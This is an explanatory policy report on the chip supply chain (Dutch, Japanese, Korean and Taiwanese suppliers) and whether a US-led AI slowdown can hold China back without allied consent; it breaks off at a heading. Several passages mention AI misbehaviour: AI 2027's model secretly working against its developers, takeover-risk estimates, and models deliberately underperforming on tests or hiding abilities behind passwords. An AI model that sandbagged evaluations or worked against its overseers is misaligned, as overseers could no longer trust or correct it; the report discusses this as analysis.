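# Allied chip-supplying states and a US-led AI slowdown

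## Slowing down from a lead, and the four places that supply advanced chipmaking

In a US-led AI slowdown, the United States government slows the development of the country's most capable AI systems, without a binding agreement with China, while trying to keep Chinese developers behind. China promises nothing, and the US government can start or stop whenever it likes. The US can slow down without falling behind only if it has a lead, meaning how far the best American AI developers are ahead of the best Chinese ones, measured in months of progress at the normal pace. China is behind partly because it cannot freely buy the most advanced chips, the memory that goes with them, or the machines that make both. Most of these come from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

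The case for slowing down comes from AI safety research. Many people in that field worry that companies will build systems more capable than any human expert before anyone knows how to make such systems reliably do what people intend, a problem they call alignment. Work on alignment takes time, and a developer with a competitor a few weeks behind has little time for it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy essay from the American company that makes the Claude models, argues that in a close race companies are likely to release models sooner and with fewer precautions, and governments may put off regulation for fear of falling behind. Anthropic offers this as a reason to stay ahead and does not propose a slowdown. It also competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, though that does not make its argument about racing wrong.

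Nick Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls for a lead of at least a year. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), describes a lead of one to three years. Both call slowing down from a lead Plan B, to distinguish it from Plan A, in which countries agree to slow down together. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the best American models were "at least several months" ahead, with a good deal of uncertainty, and that a lead of 12 to 24 months might be possible by 2028 if the United States and its allies tightened their restrictions and stopped Chinese laboratories from copying American models. So the plans probably call for a bigger lead than the United States has.

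The lead must also outlast the work it allows time for. Suppose the US leads by twelve months, and the government halts the training of new frontier models so that researchers can concentrate on alignment. If Chinese developers keep their old pace, they catch up after twelve months, when a research programme that needs eighteen is two-thirds done. If they get more and better chips during the pause, they catch up sooner, perhaps in ten months or eight.

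### Compute and export controls

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, often many thousands of them wired together in a data centre. Research also needs compute, because researchers usually find out whether a new training method works by trying it. Anthropic puts a lot of weight on this need. Better algorithms can make up for some missing chips, but researchers find them by running experiments, which also require chips. A rival short of chips trains smaller models, tries fewer ideas and serves fewer customers.

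Chinese executives have said much the same. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Greg Allen's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, quotes Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as saying in July 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, called the shortage of chips and computing resources the company's most severe problem.

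The United States has a large lead over China in AI hardware. Christian Chung writes in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* that the United States has roughly ten times as many advanced AI chips as China. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps that projects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total processing power as the American designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

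The size of the lead in chips doesn't reliably predict the size of the lead in models, though. A tenfold lead in chips has coincided with a lead in models that Anthropic can only estimate at several months or more. Anthropic attributes this mismatch to the talent of Chinese researchers, loopholes in the restrictions, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Restricting chips slows a rival down, but nobody has a reliable formula for how much.

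The restrictions are export controls, which legally require exporters to get a licence, which the government can refuse, before sending certain goods, software or services abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides on licences and keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations whose access to controlled goods it restricts. The Netherlands and Japan run their own licensing systems under their own laws.

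### One chip from design to data centre

Nvidia's Blackwell is a convenient chip to follow. It is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a processor that does many simple calculations at once, as AI models require. Nvidia designs it in California but owns no factory that could make it.

The United States is strongest at the design step. Three American companies account for over 75% of advanced chip design, according to *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, a paper from American Compass, a think tank that wants to ban sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China.

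Nvidia sends the finished design to a foundry, a firm that manufactures chips for other companies. Blackwell's foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which uses a process it calls N4. The 4 refers to nanometres, or billionths of a metre, although such names stopped matching any real measurement on the chip long ago. A smaller number still means finer circuits, which can do more computing with the same area and electricity.

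In the factory, a disc of silicon called a wafer passes repeatedly through the same set of machines, which build up its circuitry layer by layer. First, a coater spreads a light-sensitive film over the wafer. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the film, and a developer washes away the unwanted parts. Etching tools cut the pattern into the material underneath, and deposition tools add a thin film of new material for the next layer.

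Lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light, is the chipmaking step for which another supplier is hardest to find. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and newer ones use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), whose shorter wavelength prints finer patterns. According to American Compass, chipmakers roughly use DUV for processes between 40 and 7 nanometres, and EUV for 5 nanometres and below and for some 7-nanometre chips. Blackwell therefore needs EUV, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. ASML has some competition in DUV from Nikon and Canon in Japan and from the Chinese firm SMEE, according to *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom*.

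TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, a ranking by a market research firm, puts ASML first, with $27.5 billion of a $136.2 billion market for chipmaking equipment, or about a fifth. That share understates ASML's position, because it is the only supplier of EUV machines. This makes EUV a chokepoint, a step that so few firms can perform that their government can deny it to others. ASML itself relies on many other firms. Its *2025 Annual Report* gives a total of 5,100 suppliers and sales of 535 machines for the year. American Compass, citing the US chip industry's trade association, says that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers do a significant part of their manufacturing and research in the United States.

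Tokyo Electron, in Japan, makes most of the machines that coat wafers before lithography and develop them afterwards. Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026) puts Tokyo Electron's 2025 share of the world market at 91% for these machines and 23% for dry etching, which cuts with reactive gases. Envalith wrote the report at Tokyo Electron's request and did not check the company's figures. Tokyo Electron also sells deposition tools.

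American companies also make etching and deposition tools. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which makes inspection equipment, are in TechInsights' top five toolmakers, along with ASML and Tokyo Electron. American Compass quotes a 2023 US government estimate that American, Japanese and Dutch companies together hold 90% of the equipment market.

The difference between 91% and 23% matters for export controls. If the Japanese government refused to license coaters, a Chinese factory would have few other places to buy them. If only the Japanese or only the US government refused to license etching tools, the factory could buy them from the other country. When companies in several countries sell similar machines, one government's refusal mostly moves the sale to a competitor in another country, unless the other governments also refuse.

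Toolmakers also service the machines they sell. Allen lists these services as planning the factory, installation, repairs, fixing problems in operation and training the customer's staff. A government that controls services can therefore still affect machines that its companies delivered years ago.

TSMC uses the machines to manufacture the chips. The market research firm Counterpoint Research puts its share of foundry revenue at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year earlier. Samsung, in South Korea, had 6%, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5%. TrendForce, another research firm, counts slightly differently and put TSMC's share at 72.5% in the second quarter, when Counterpoint had it at 73% (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026).

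These shares cover chips of every kind, including the cheap ones in cars and washing machines. TSMC's share of chips made with processes below 7 nanometres is more relevant to AI, and American Compass puts it at 80 to 90%. That estimate is based on a 2024 source, which makes it the oldest of these figures.

An AI processor also needs fast memory, because it calculates faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, supplies data faster by stacking memory chips and placing the stack right beside the processor, with a very large number of connections between the two. Three companies dominate the supply. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, so the two South Korean companies together had more than four-fifths.

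Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix in HBM revenue. The Korean journalist 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that the investment bank Bernstein used South Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Which company leads makes little difference to export controls, because the South Korean government regulates both.

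South Korean memory production depends in turn on Dutch machines. Memory makers have been adopting EUV, and ASML's revenue from South Korea grew 27% in 2025, which Counterpoint Research attributes to demand for HBM.

Packaging then joins the processor and the memory, which is difficult manufacturing work for advanced AI chips. TSMC's version, CoWoS, sets the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin base full of fine wiring. Counterpoint wrote that AI-related demand still exceeded supply in the third quarter of 2026, both in the most advanced manufacturing processes and in advanced packaging. Even a customer with a good design and plenty of money may therefore have to wait.

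The chain ends with the companies that fill data centres with these chips, and most of the biggest are American. Allen expected five of them (Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle) to spend more than $450 billion together on AI in 2026. A leading chip cost between $25,000 and $60,000 at the time.

### American dependence on the same suppliers

The United States has more of this chain at home than any of the other four. It has the leading designers, three of the five largest toolmakers and one of the three big makers of HBM, and TSMC is expanding production in Arizona. Yet for Blackwells and most other advanced AI chips, American companies, like everyone else, depend on Dutch lithography machines, Japanese coaters, a Taiwanese foundry and, usually, South Korean memory.

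The balance seems unlikely to shift soon, judging by where chipmakers are installing new machines. The Semiconductor Equipment Association of Japan, SEAJ (2026), counted $135.1 billion of equipment sales in 2025. Sales to North America were $10.9 billion, about 8% of the total and a fifth less than in 2024. Sales to Taiwan nearly doubled to $31.5 billion, and sales to South Korea were $25.8 billion. These totals include tools for ordinary chips and memory, so they are a rough guide to AI capacity. But a factory that chipmakers did not equip in 2025 will not produce many processors in 2026 or 2027, and a lead of a year or two leaves little time to build replacements.

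The United States would still depend on chips from Taiwan and South Korea during a slowdown. The government would hold back the training of more capable models, but companies would keep running their existing models for customers, who would presumably still want them. Safety work would also need chips. Marsh's version of Plan B uses the lead for automated alignment research, in which AI systems do much of the work, and that could require a great deal of compute.

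The dependence is mutual. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix use American tools as well as Dutch and Japanese ones, which gives the US government leverage over them. That leverage is awkward to use, because cutting TSMC off from American machines or spare parts to punish a sale to China would also reduce the supply of chips to American AI companies.

Supporters of export controls often add the allies' strengths to the American total. Chung describes a US-led coalition that controls "virtually every critical node" in the advanced chip supply chain, which is a fair description of where the companies are. But the coalition consists of five governments with their own laws and interests, and of companies that earn a lot of money in China. Tokyo Electron got 34% of its revenue there in its last financial year, according to Envalith. China bought $49.3 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, more than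 any other market, according to SEAJ, even though controls on the most advanced machines were already in force.

This leaves two questions about any plan to build a lead and then use it to slow down. Does a plan that the US government writes for itself need the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, or could American law and American machines hold China back without their consent? If it does need them, will they keep cooperating for as long as the slowdown lasts?

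## The view that one government can hold the gap

Plan B is attractive partly because only one government has to agree to it. Plan A needs a deal with China and a way for each country to check the other's data centres. Under Plan B, a president can start with American law and American companies. That covers a great deal, since the leading AI developers are American.

A single government can also move fast, because it doesn't need allied parliaments to vote. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher whose team at the AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026, he recalls that the Trump administration abruptly went from opposing all AI regulation to ordering export controls on Anthropic's Claude and a stop to its deployment, for fear that users could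 get round its safeguards.

### How the plans get a lead

Greenblatt sorts strategies against misaligned AI into five plans, A to E, by how much political will each requires. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation, which would allow about ten years of safety work. Under Plan B, the US government would provide one to three years, and under Plan C, a leading company would use its own lead of two to nine months. Plan D relies on a small team with little support, and under Plan E almost nobody is trying. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, rising to 75% under Plan E.

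In Plan B, the government therefore provides the extra lead time. If a company already has a nine-month lead, the government needs to add at least three months. If the company has a two-month lead and the plan calls for three years, the government needs to add nearly three years. It can do this only by speeding up American developers or holding back Chinese ones.

Marsh is more specific about how to use the lead. Besides building the lead, the United States would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work as well as people do. It would build the most capable AGI it could still control and use it for alignment research while the lead lasts. The government would work with willing developers and sabotage unwilling ones, including Chinese projects.

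That description of Plan B doesn't mention the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. Marsh does want officials to understand "the chip supply chain and the geopolitical issues surrounding it", but thinks the US could do some of the work without foreign help. For example, Marsh thinks American intelligence agencies could find a high proportion of the world's AI chips for a proposed registry, because the data centres that hold them are large and run hot.

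Marsh is undecided about export controls and reports that opinions within the AI Futures Project vary. A bigger lead would let the US put more resources into safety. But if China wanted an agreement and the US didn't, a stronger American position could make one less likely. Kokotajlo has no strong opinion on the controls either. He told 80,000 Hours that he would "either repeal them or enforce them", because smuggled chips that even the Chinese government can't locate would make a deal harder to verify.

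Plan B needs a lead of at least a year, but some of the people who describe it aren't sure they support export controls, the main tool for holding China back. They prefer Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, so they judge export controls partly by their effect on the chances of a deal.

In July 2026 Kokotajlo described Plan B as using up the American lead in AI while trying to "fight China", so that Chinese AI can't overtake American AI. In his team's short scenario, the two countries first try to negotiate but fail because the US won't let China verify American compliance. Some versions of Plan B include sabotage. In a 2026 model of attacks on data centres and chip factories, sabotage gained only a few years.

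*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a more aggressive scenario called the US National Project. In it, the US government takes increasingly direct control of American AI development, tries to stop other countries from advancing, and races to build systems far more capable than human experts. Barnett and Scher think the project is too dangerous and want an internationally coordinated halt. The project needs the same kind of lead as Plan B, and it could turn into a slowdown. If the government had merged the American developers, it would have fewer organisations to slow down.

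Barnett and Scher are firmer than Marsh about export controls. They write that the US needs strong ones, and they assume these cover chipmaking machines as well as chips. They recognize that the controls could backfire, for instance by "pushing away allies" or by encouraging China to build its own supply chain, but leave this as a research question. They also leave open which other countries would take part in the project, whether the US should attract them with access to AI or threaten them with sanctions, and how far China could slow chip production elsewhere by withholding raw minerals.

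The most detailed account of an American slowdown is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. It follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the US and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. They wrote its two endings as forecasts and don't endorse many of the choices in either. In September 2027, with DeepCent two months behind, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its best model is working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo in October. In the slowdown ending, a committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain eventually shuts the model down and trains a weaker one whose reasoning people can read.

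By December the lead is gone, and OpenBrain recovers mainly because it gets more compute. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US government direct private industry for national defence. He shuts down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times what DeepCent has. By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again. Its AI makes research 200 times faster, compared with 150 times for DeepCent's, and American cyberattacks slow Chinese progress by 40%.

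This is the best case for the view that one government is enough. American companies already own the compute, and the president uses an American law to move it, so the Dutch and South Korean governments don't have to agree to anything.

But the story depends on allied cooperation that it never describes. By mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, from smuggled Taiwanese chips, older chips and domestic ones about three years behind. Chinese chips presumably stay three years behind because China can't buy the machines needed to make better ones, and some of those machines are Dutch and Japanese. The Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments play no part in the slowdown ending. Taiwan matters because TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips, and Chinese hawks want to act against the island. The US keeps its allies "out of the loop" about its best models, and they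 are outraged when they find out. The story leaves out whether they would then keep refusing to sell the machines to China.

Allied chip supply hardly matters in *AI 2027*, because OpenBrain slows down in October and is ahead again by February, so the chips it needs already exist. A slowdown of one to three years would depend much more on new chips. 80,000 Hours links to an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that pace, the chips in place at the start of a slowdown would provide about two-thirds of total capacity after four months, under a third after a year, and about 3% after three years. Over the longer leads that Greenblatt describes, most of the compute would come from chips made during the slowdown, and the most important factories making them are in Taiwan and South Korea.

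### Whose consent each step needs

A plan like this requires the US to build a lead, deny China chips, machines and servicing, maintain its own supply, and then slow down. The table separates what the US government can do to its own companies from what other governments would have to allow or forbid. It excludes US claims to authority over foreign-made goods.

| Step | What the US can do alone | Whose consent it also needs |
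|---|---|---|
| Build the lead | Pool American compute, protect models and research secrets | None for existing chips; the supplier states for most new ones |
| Deny chips | Refuse licences for chips from Nvidia and other American designers | Taiwan and South Korea, for Chinese designs made in their foundries; South Korea, for its memory |
| Deny machines | Refuse licences for American tools | The Netherlands and Japan, for theirs |
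| Stop servicing | Withdraw American engineers and parts | The Netherlands and Japan, for their companies' engineers and parts |
| Keep US supply flowing | Use Micron's memory and the factories on American soil | All four, by continuing to allow sales |
| Slow down | Restrict American developers | None abroad |

The US government isn't using all the power it has over chips. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China lawfully buys large volumes of advanced AI chips and gets round export controls through cloud services, where a customer uses chips in somebody else's data centre. The US could restrict its own companies' chip sales and cloud services without other governments' agreement.

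Smuggling is harder to stop. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that recent news of smuggling and loopholes suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China. The American Action Forum, a think tank, points out that buyers can hide behind subsidiaries and intermediary companies. When those companies are abroad, American investigators usually need help from the local authorities.

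Controls on American designs also do nothing about chips designed in China. Refusing Nvidia a licence doesn't stop Huawei from sending its own design to a foreign foundry, or a South Korean company from selling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) directly to a Chinese customer.

American authority over chipmaking machines is more limited. The US can stop Applied Materials from shipping an etching tool, but only the Dutch government can refuse ASML a Dutch licence. According to American Action Forum, American controls have historically been stricter than European and Asian ones, which has let foreign companies fill the gap left by American suppliers. Anyone proposing to rely on American refusals alone would have to explain why this wouldn't happen again.

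Servicing has the same problem. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that gaps in servicing rules and post-sale checks let Chinese factories keep restricted tools. Some of those gaps may be in American rules, and the US can fix those. But if the engineer, the spare part and the machine all come from Japan, Japan's government is the obvious one to stop the repair.

A US government planning a slowdown can keep its own supply flowing much more easily than it can deny machines to China. TSMC and SK Hynix want to sell to American customers, and their governments have little reason to stop them. Denying machines to China requires a government to step in, and its companies lose money when they turn Chinese customers away.

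The government also has to know how big its lead is, which Barnett and Scher say is difficult for several reasons. Chinese developers could make their models do badly on tests or lock some abilities behind a password, and researchers don't know how to establish the upper limit of what a model can do. American intelligence agencies can work on this without anyone's permission, but if they mistake a six-month lead for a twelve-month one, safety researchers get half the time they were promised.

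The slowdown itself needs no foreign consent. Kokotajlo suggests a rule that AI companies use 20% of their compute for research and training, down from what he thinks is perhaps half, and the other 80% to serve customers. Officials could check this fairly easily, because they would only need to know roughly what each data centre was doing. Kokotajlo guesses that this would slow AI progress by 25% or perhaps 50%.

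The American government may need new powers for stronger measures. Marsh mentions possible legislation that would explicitly let it consolidate compute, which suggests that the Defense Production Act might be harder to use for this than it is in *AI 2027*. But Congress could grant those powers without consulting the supplier states.

The US can slow its own AI development and refuse to sell American chips to China without allied help, but it can't withhold Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines on its own authority unless it can control what foreign companies do. That limit matters less if the machines are less important than they seem.

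### Compelling the suppliers

The US government might be able to force foreign companies to comply, whatever their own governments want. Its main legal tool is the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. A company that defied the rule could lose American parts, software and customers. If that threat works, Plan B doesn't need the supplier states' agreement, as long as they comply.

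For the US to hold the gap alone, its authority has to cover the particular machine, part or repair that China needs. The supplier also has to expect to lose more by defying the US than it would earn in China. That is probably true of many suppliers, but less obviously true of one like Tokyo Electron, which has about a third of its revenue at stake.

The company's own government also has to let it comply. The Dutch or Japanese government might privately welcome American pressure, because it could then blame Washington for the lost sales. Or it might resent the pressure enough to help its companies resist.

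The threat also has to be believable, and it is least believable against the companies that matter most. Cutting ASML off from American parts would also hurt American AI companies, as would cutting off TSMC. The US could choose a smaller punishment, such as a fine, but that would be easier to put up with.

It is awkward for the US to threaten a Dutch company for selling machines to China while American companies lawfully sell advanced chips there. A slowdown could make this worse, because Dutch and Japanese companies would be giving up revenue to protect an American lead that American developers had deliberately stopped extending. The Dutch and Japanese governments might accept that if they shared the worry about AI safety and had some say in how the US used the time. They would have much less reason to accept it if they first heard of the plan through a threat.

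Even if compulsion works at first, it has to keep working for a year or more. ASML's customers in China will still want machines eighteen months in, and American officials will still have to catch violations and punish them. Compulsion may well be enough for a short slowdown, but over three years the companies and governments the US relies on would have several chances to stop complying.

### Slowing China by slowing the United States

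Kokotajlo's argument is different. He thinks so much Chinese progress comes from American progress that the US can slow China by slowing itself. In the 80,000 Hours interview he called this, ironically, "the most effective way to slow down Chinese AI progress". He was speaking off the top of his head and asked listeners to treat his ideas as tentative.

Companies can copy some ideas without access to secrets. Anthropic invested heavily in coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, and other companies did the same because everyone could see that it was working. Other ideas leak. Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated all the American AI companies, though he says there isn't much transparency about this. Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation.

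If Chinese developers only copied, the US wouldn't need a lead. A copier can catch up with the leader but can't get past, so stopping American progress would eventually stop Chinese progress too. Kokotajlo doesn't go this far, and he expects his rule on compute to let China catch up a little.

According to Brookings, the Chinese company Zhipu built GLM-5, a model with coding abilities similar to those of American systems, entirely on domestic chips. Kokotajlo uses coding as an example of an American success that others copied, so GLM-5 fits his argument. But if Zhipu could do this on Chinese chips, withholding American chips may hold China back less than supporters of export controls hope. Chinese chips can still be made with foreign machines, so GLM-5 doesn't show that China could manage without Dutch and Japanese suppliers.

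Chinese developers also wouldn't slow down immediately. If they are six months behind, they have roughly six months of American work left to copy after the Americans stop, and the lead shrinks as they copy it. After that, their progress depends on how well they can do new research themselves, which takes good researchers and a lot of compute. How much compute they have depends partly on whether the supplier states keep refusing to sell to them. Kokotajlo's argument makes allied consent less urgent at the start of a slowdown, but consent matters more the longer the slowdown lasts.

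This argument also conflicts with the usual advice for building a lead. Anthropic wants the US to stop distillation, and Barnett and Scher list protecting research secrets among the things a National Project would need. If these measures work, Chinese developers fall further behind but also depend less on American work, so a later American slowdown affects them less. Kokotajlo's proposed rule could have the opposite effect, because companies that put 80% of their compute into serving customers might produce more output for Chinese developers to distil.

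The argument probably weakens as AI gets better at research. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent doesn't slow down when OpenBrain does. China has already lost its last spy inside OpenBrain, but by December 2027 AI systems are doing all the AI research in both countries, and DeepCent catches up without new American ideas. The scenario is only a forecast, but the problem it describes is serious for Plan B. In Marsh's version, the US uses its lead after it has built AGI that can do alignment research. If China is only a year behind at that point, its own systems may soon be able to do AI research too, and China would have much less need to copy American ideas.

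## The view that the gap depends on allied consent

The opposite view is that the US lead over China depends on the governments that regulate the chip suppliers. Its proponents accept that Washington can restrict Nvidia on its own. But they think China is behind largely because it lacks chipmaking machines, and that the US can't keep those machines out of China for years unless the governments that license them want to help.

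### Jurisdiction over a chokepoint

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) sets out the theory that best supports this view. It argues that global economic networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs. One of its examples is SWIFT, the service banks use to send each other payment instructions. European and American banks set it up in 1973, and by 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Every bank that joined made SWIFT more useful to the others, so a bank that loses access has no comparable alternative.

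Farrell and Newman call it "weaponized interdependence" when a government uses its control of a hub against other countries. The government can watch what passes through the hub (the panopticon effect) or shut others out of it (the chokepoint effect).

To do this, a government needs jurisdiction over the hub, as well as the laws and agencies to use it. The US has jurisdiction over much of the internet, for example, and can collect information from it, but has no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, so the US shares jurisdiction with European governments. Farrell and Newman expect the US and its allies to be able to shut others out of SWIFT "so long as they agree".

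Chipmaking looks more like SWIFT than like the internet because a few states share control of its hubs. ASML falls under Dutch jurisdiction, Tokyo Electron under Japanese, SK Hynix under South Korean and TSMC under Taiwanese. The US has some authority over all four because they use American tools or do some of their work in the US, but each company's home government has the most direct authority over it. Farrell and Newman write that states that share control of hubs may need to coordinate.

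Their second condition matters inside Europe. In a paper on EU export controls, the Dutch government told its parliament that the EU has little legal basis to introduce its own uniform controls. The Dutch government therefore decides whether an ASML machine can be exported.

Farrell and Newman's theory fits chips imperfectly. SWIFT can cut a bank off at once, but a lithography machine that ASML delivered three years ago keeps working, so ASML is a hub mainly for new machines, spare parts and repairs. The theory also excludes goods that many companies sell without shared infrastructure. Tokyo Electron is therefore a hub for coaters but an ordinary competitor in etching tools.

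Their article also describes a case that supports the opposing view. In 2018 Donald Trump reimposed sanctions on Iran, many of which applied to foreign companies even if they had no presence in the United States. France's finance minister complained that the US was not the "economic policeman of the planet", but the sanctions still had serious effects, largely because the US is so important to the global financial network. A government without jurisdiction over ASML's sales may still be able to threaten the company through other hubs, so the case for consent can't rest on legal authority alone. It also depends on whether willing governments do things that companies won't do out of fear.

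### What a willing government adds

Suppose a Chinese factory wants a restricted Japanese coater and orders it through a trading company in a third country. The exporter applies to the Japanese government for a licence. A licensing officer in Tokyo can ask what the trading company has bought before and whether the factory it names as the end user has any need for a coater. If the answers look suspicious, the officer can refuse the licence, and customs officers can hold the machine at the port. American officials might learn of the sale from intelligence, but they would still have to ask Japan to stop the shipment.

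The home government can also require a licence for a repair visit and punish an engineer who goes without one. If an employee copies a design and takes it to a Chinese competitor, local police can search the employee's house the same day. American prosecutors can bring charges too, but they may wait years for an arrest.

Engineers who service chipmaking machines are also a source of information. In June 2026 the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, held a private roundtable on chip controls. According to CEPA's *From Washington to Veldhoven* (2026), some participants suggested that ending the servicing of ASML's DUV machines in China could backfire, because the Chinese would then be free to take the machines apart and copy them. That argument suits ASML, whose head of US government relations attended. But an engineer who regularly visits a factory does learn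 which machines it has and roughly what it uses them for. This is a small panopticon effect, and the Dutch government is better placed than the American one to ask ASML what its engineers have learned.

A dispute in June 2026 shows why that matters. US officials told ASML they were concerned that China might have one of its most advanced machines. ASML said it was fully committed to following the rules and had already denied earlier rumours. When asked about this in parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the cabinet was in good and regular contact with chip companies and paid constant attention to compliance. That reply is weak evidence of good enforcement, since it comes from the government responsible for enforcement. But checking the claim properly would require reviewing ASML's delivery and service records, which the Dutch authorities can demand directly.

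The US government is trying to get more help at ports. In August 2026 the State Department invited bids for a system, starting in Panama, that would compare cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records to flag suspicious shipments. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) puts the maximum award at $50 million, but its reporters could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had received the money. Each country's law would still govern what its customs officers did with the warnings.

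Consent gives the US access to these powers, but a government that agrees to controls may still enforce them weakly, especially when a big national company loses sales. Compulsion can also achieve a good deal, because large companies have compliance departments and are keen to avoid American penalties. Local enforcement probably adds most against those who hide their activities, such as smugglers, front companies and thieves.

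### Who holds the view

The Dutch government holds a version of this view in which allies should agree on controls but the Netherlands may refuse them. Members of parliament asked it about the MATCH Act, a US bill that would give allies 150 days to match US controls on chipmaking equipment or face US restrictions. The government answered that international consultation is the standard and that it seeks agreement with as many countries as possible, but that each country ultimately decides which controls its own national security requires. It added that it was in constant contact with other countries that have the technology.

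The European Commission also worries that American controls might one day apply to Europe. According to Agence Europe's *EU member states set to authorise Commission to have EU join US Pax Silica semiconductor initiative*, the Commission planned to ask the US to confirm that the EU would have access to advanced chips without export restrictions.

In its *2028* essay, Anthropic describes the lead as a joint achievement and credits companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the US with building the technology together. Its two scenarios for 2028 depend partly on whether governments protect that technology.

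In the first scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing. Chinese chipmakers remain years behind, partly because they can't get advanced tools or have them serviced. The lead draws more countries to join the US and its allies, and the larger coalition strengthens the lead. In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Weak enforcement of the controls on chipmaking machines is one cause, along with distillation, overseas data centres and looser controls on American chips.

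The allies are essential to the first scenario, but Anthropic addresses its recommendations mainly to American policymakers. It wants them to close loopholes in the controls on machines and servicing, and doesn't explain how they would persuade the Dutch or Japanese governments to do the same. All the leading AI developers in the scenario are American, so American companies decide how to use the lead that the allies help to maintain.

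Several think tank writers are more direct about needing allies. Alina Polyakova, the president of CEPA, writes that "America cannot go it alone" and needs European, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese technology. She adds Belgium's imec to the usual list of suppliers because chipmakers rely on its laboratory to test new designs. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, argue that the US must rally its partners to keep chipmaking machines from China. None of these writers is arguing for a slowdown. Chen and Tozzi are concerned about China's military, and CEPA is concerned about competition with China.

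### Pax Silica

The closest thing to a formal chip alliance is Pax Silica, a coalition that the US State Department launched in Washington on 12 December 2025. It covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration that day: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel, Singapore and the United Kingdom, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the “Pax Silica Summit”*.

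Two of the four supplier states, the Netherlands and Taiwan, were therefore missing. The Netherlands attended the summit but didn't sign, and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes continued American attempts to persuade it to. It signed in June 2026, in the same week as the European Commission. Taiwan still hadn't signed by then. It had made a joint statement with the US about the declaration in January, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, and Focus Taiwan (2026) calls it a "non-signatory participant". By August the declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

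The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to very little. They "encourage" partnerships, intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate", and agree that it is important to cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technologies. The declaration doesn't mention export controls or China. France and several other EU countries still worried that joining might limit the EU's freedom to set its own export controls. Euronews (2026) reports that the Commission checked with the State Department and confirmed that the declaration was a political statement with no legal force.

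A second declaration followed in San Francisco on 15 November 2026. Ten countries signed, including Japan and South Korea but not the Netherlands or Taiwan. They set up five working groups and agreed on definitions of the technologies and infrastructure that need protection. Common definitions could help later, because governments can't easily coordinate licences if they disagree about what is sensitive. But Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the signatories accepted no trade bans or treaty-like obligations.

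Nothing in Pax Silica would therefore stop a supplier state from resuming sales to China. The US can pressure members in other ways. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, reports that the US drafted a letter telling 35 countries that had signed up to Pax Silica or a related AI statement that they couldn't also join China's rival AI framework. A country could meet that demand while still selling machines to Chinese factories.

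### The weakest member

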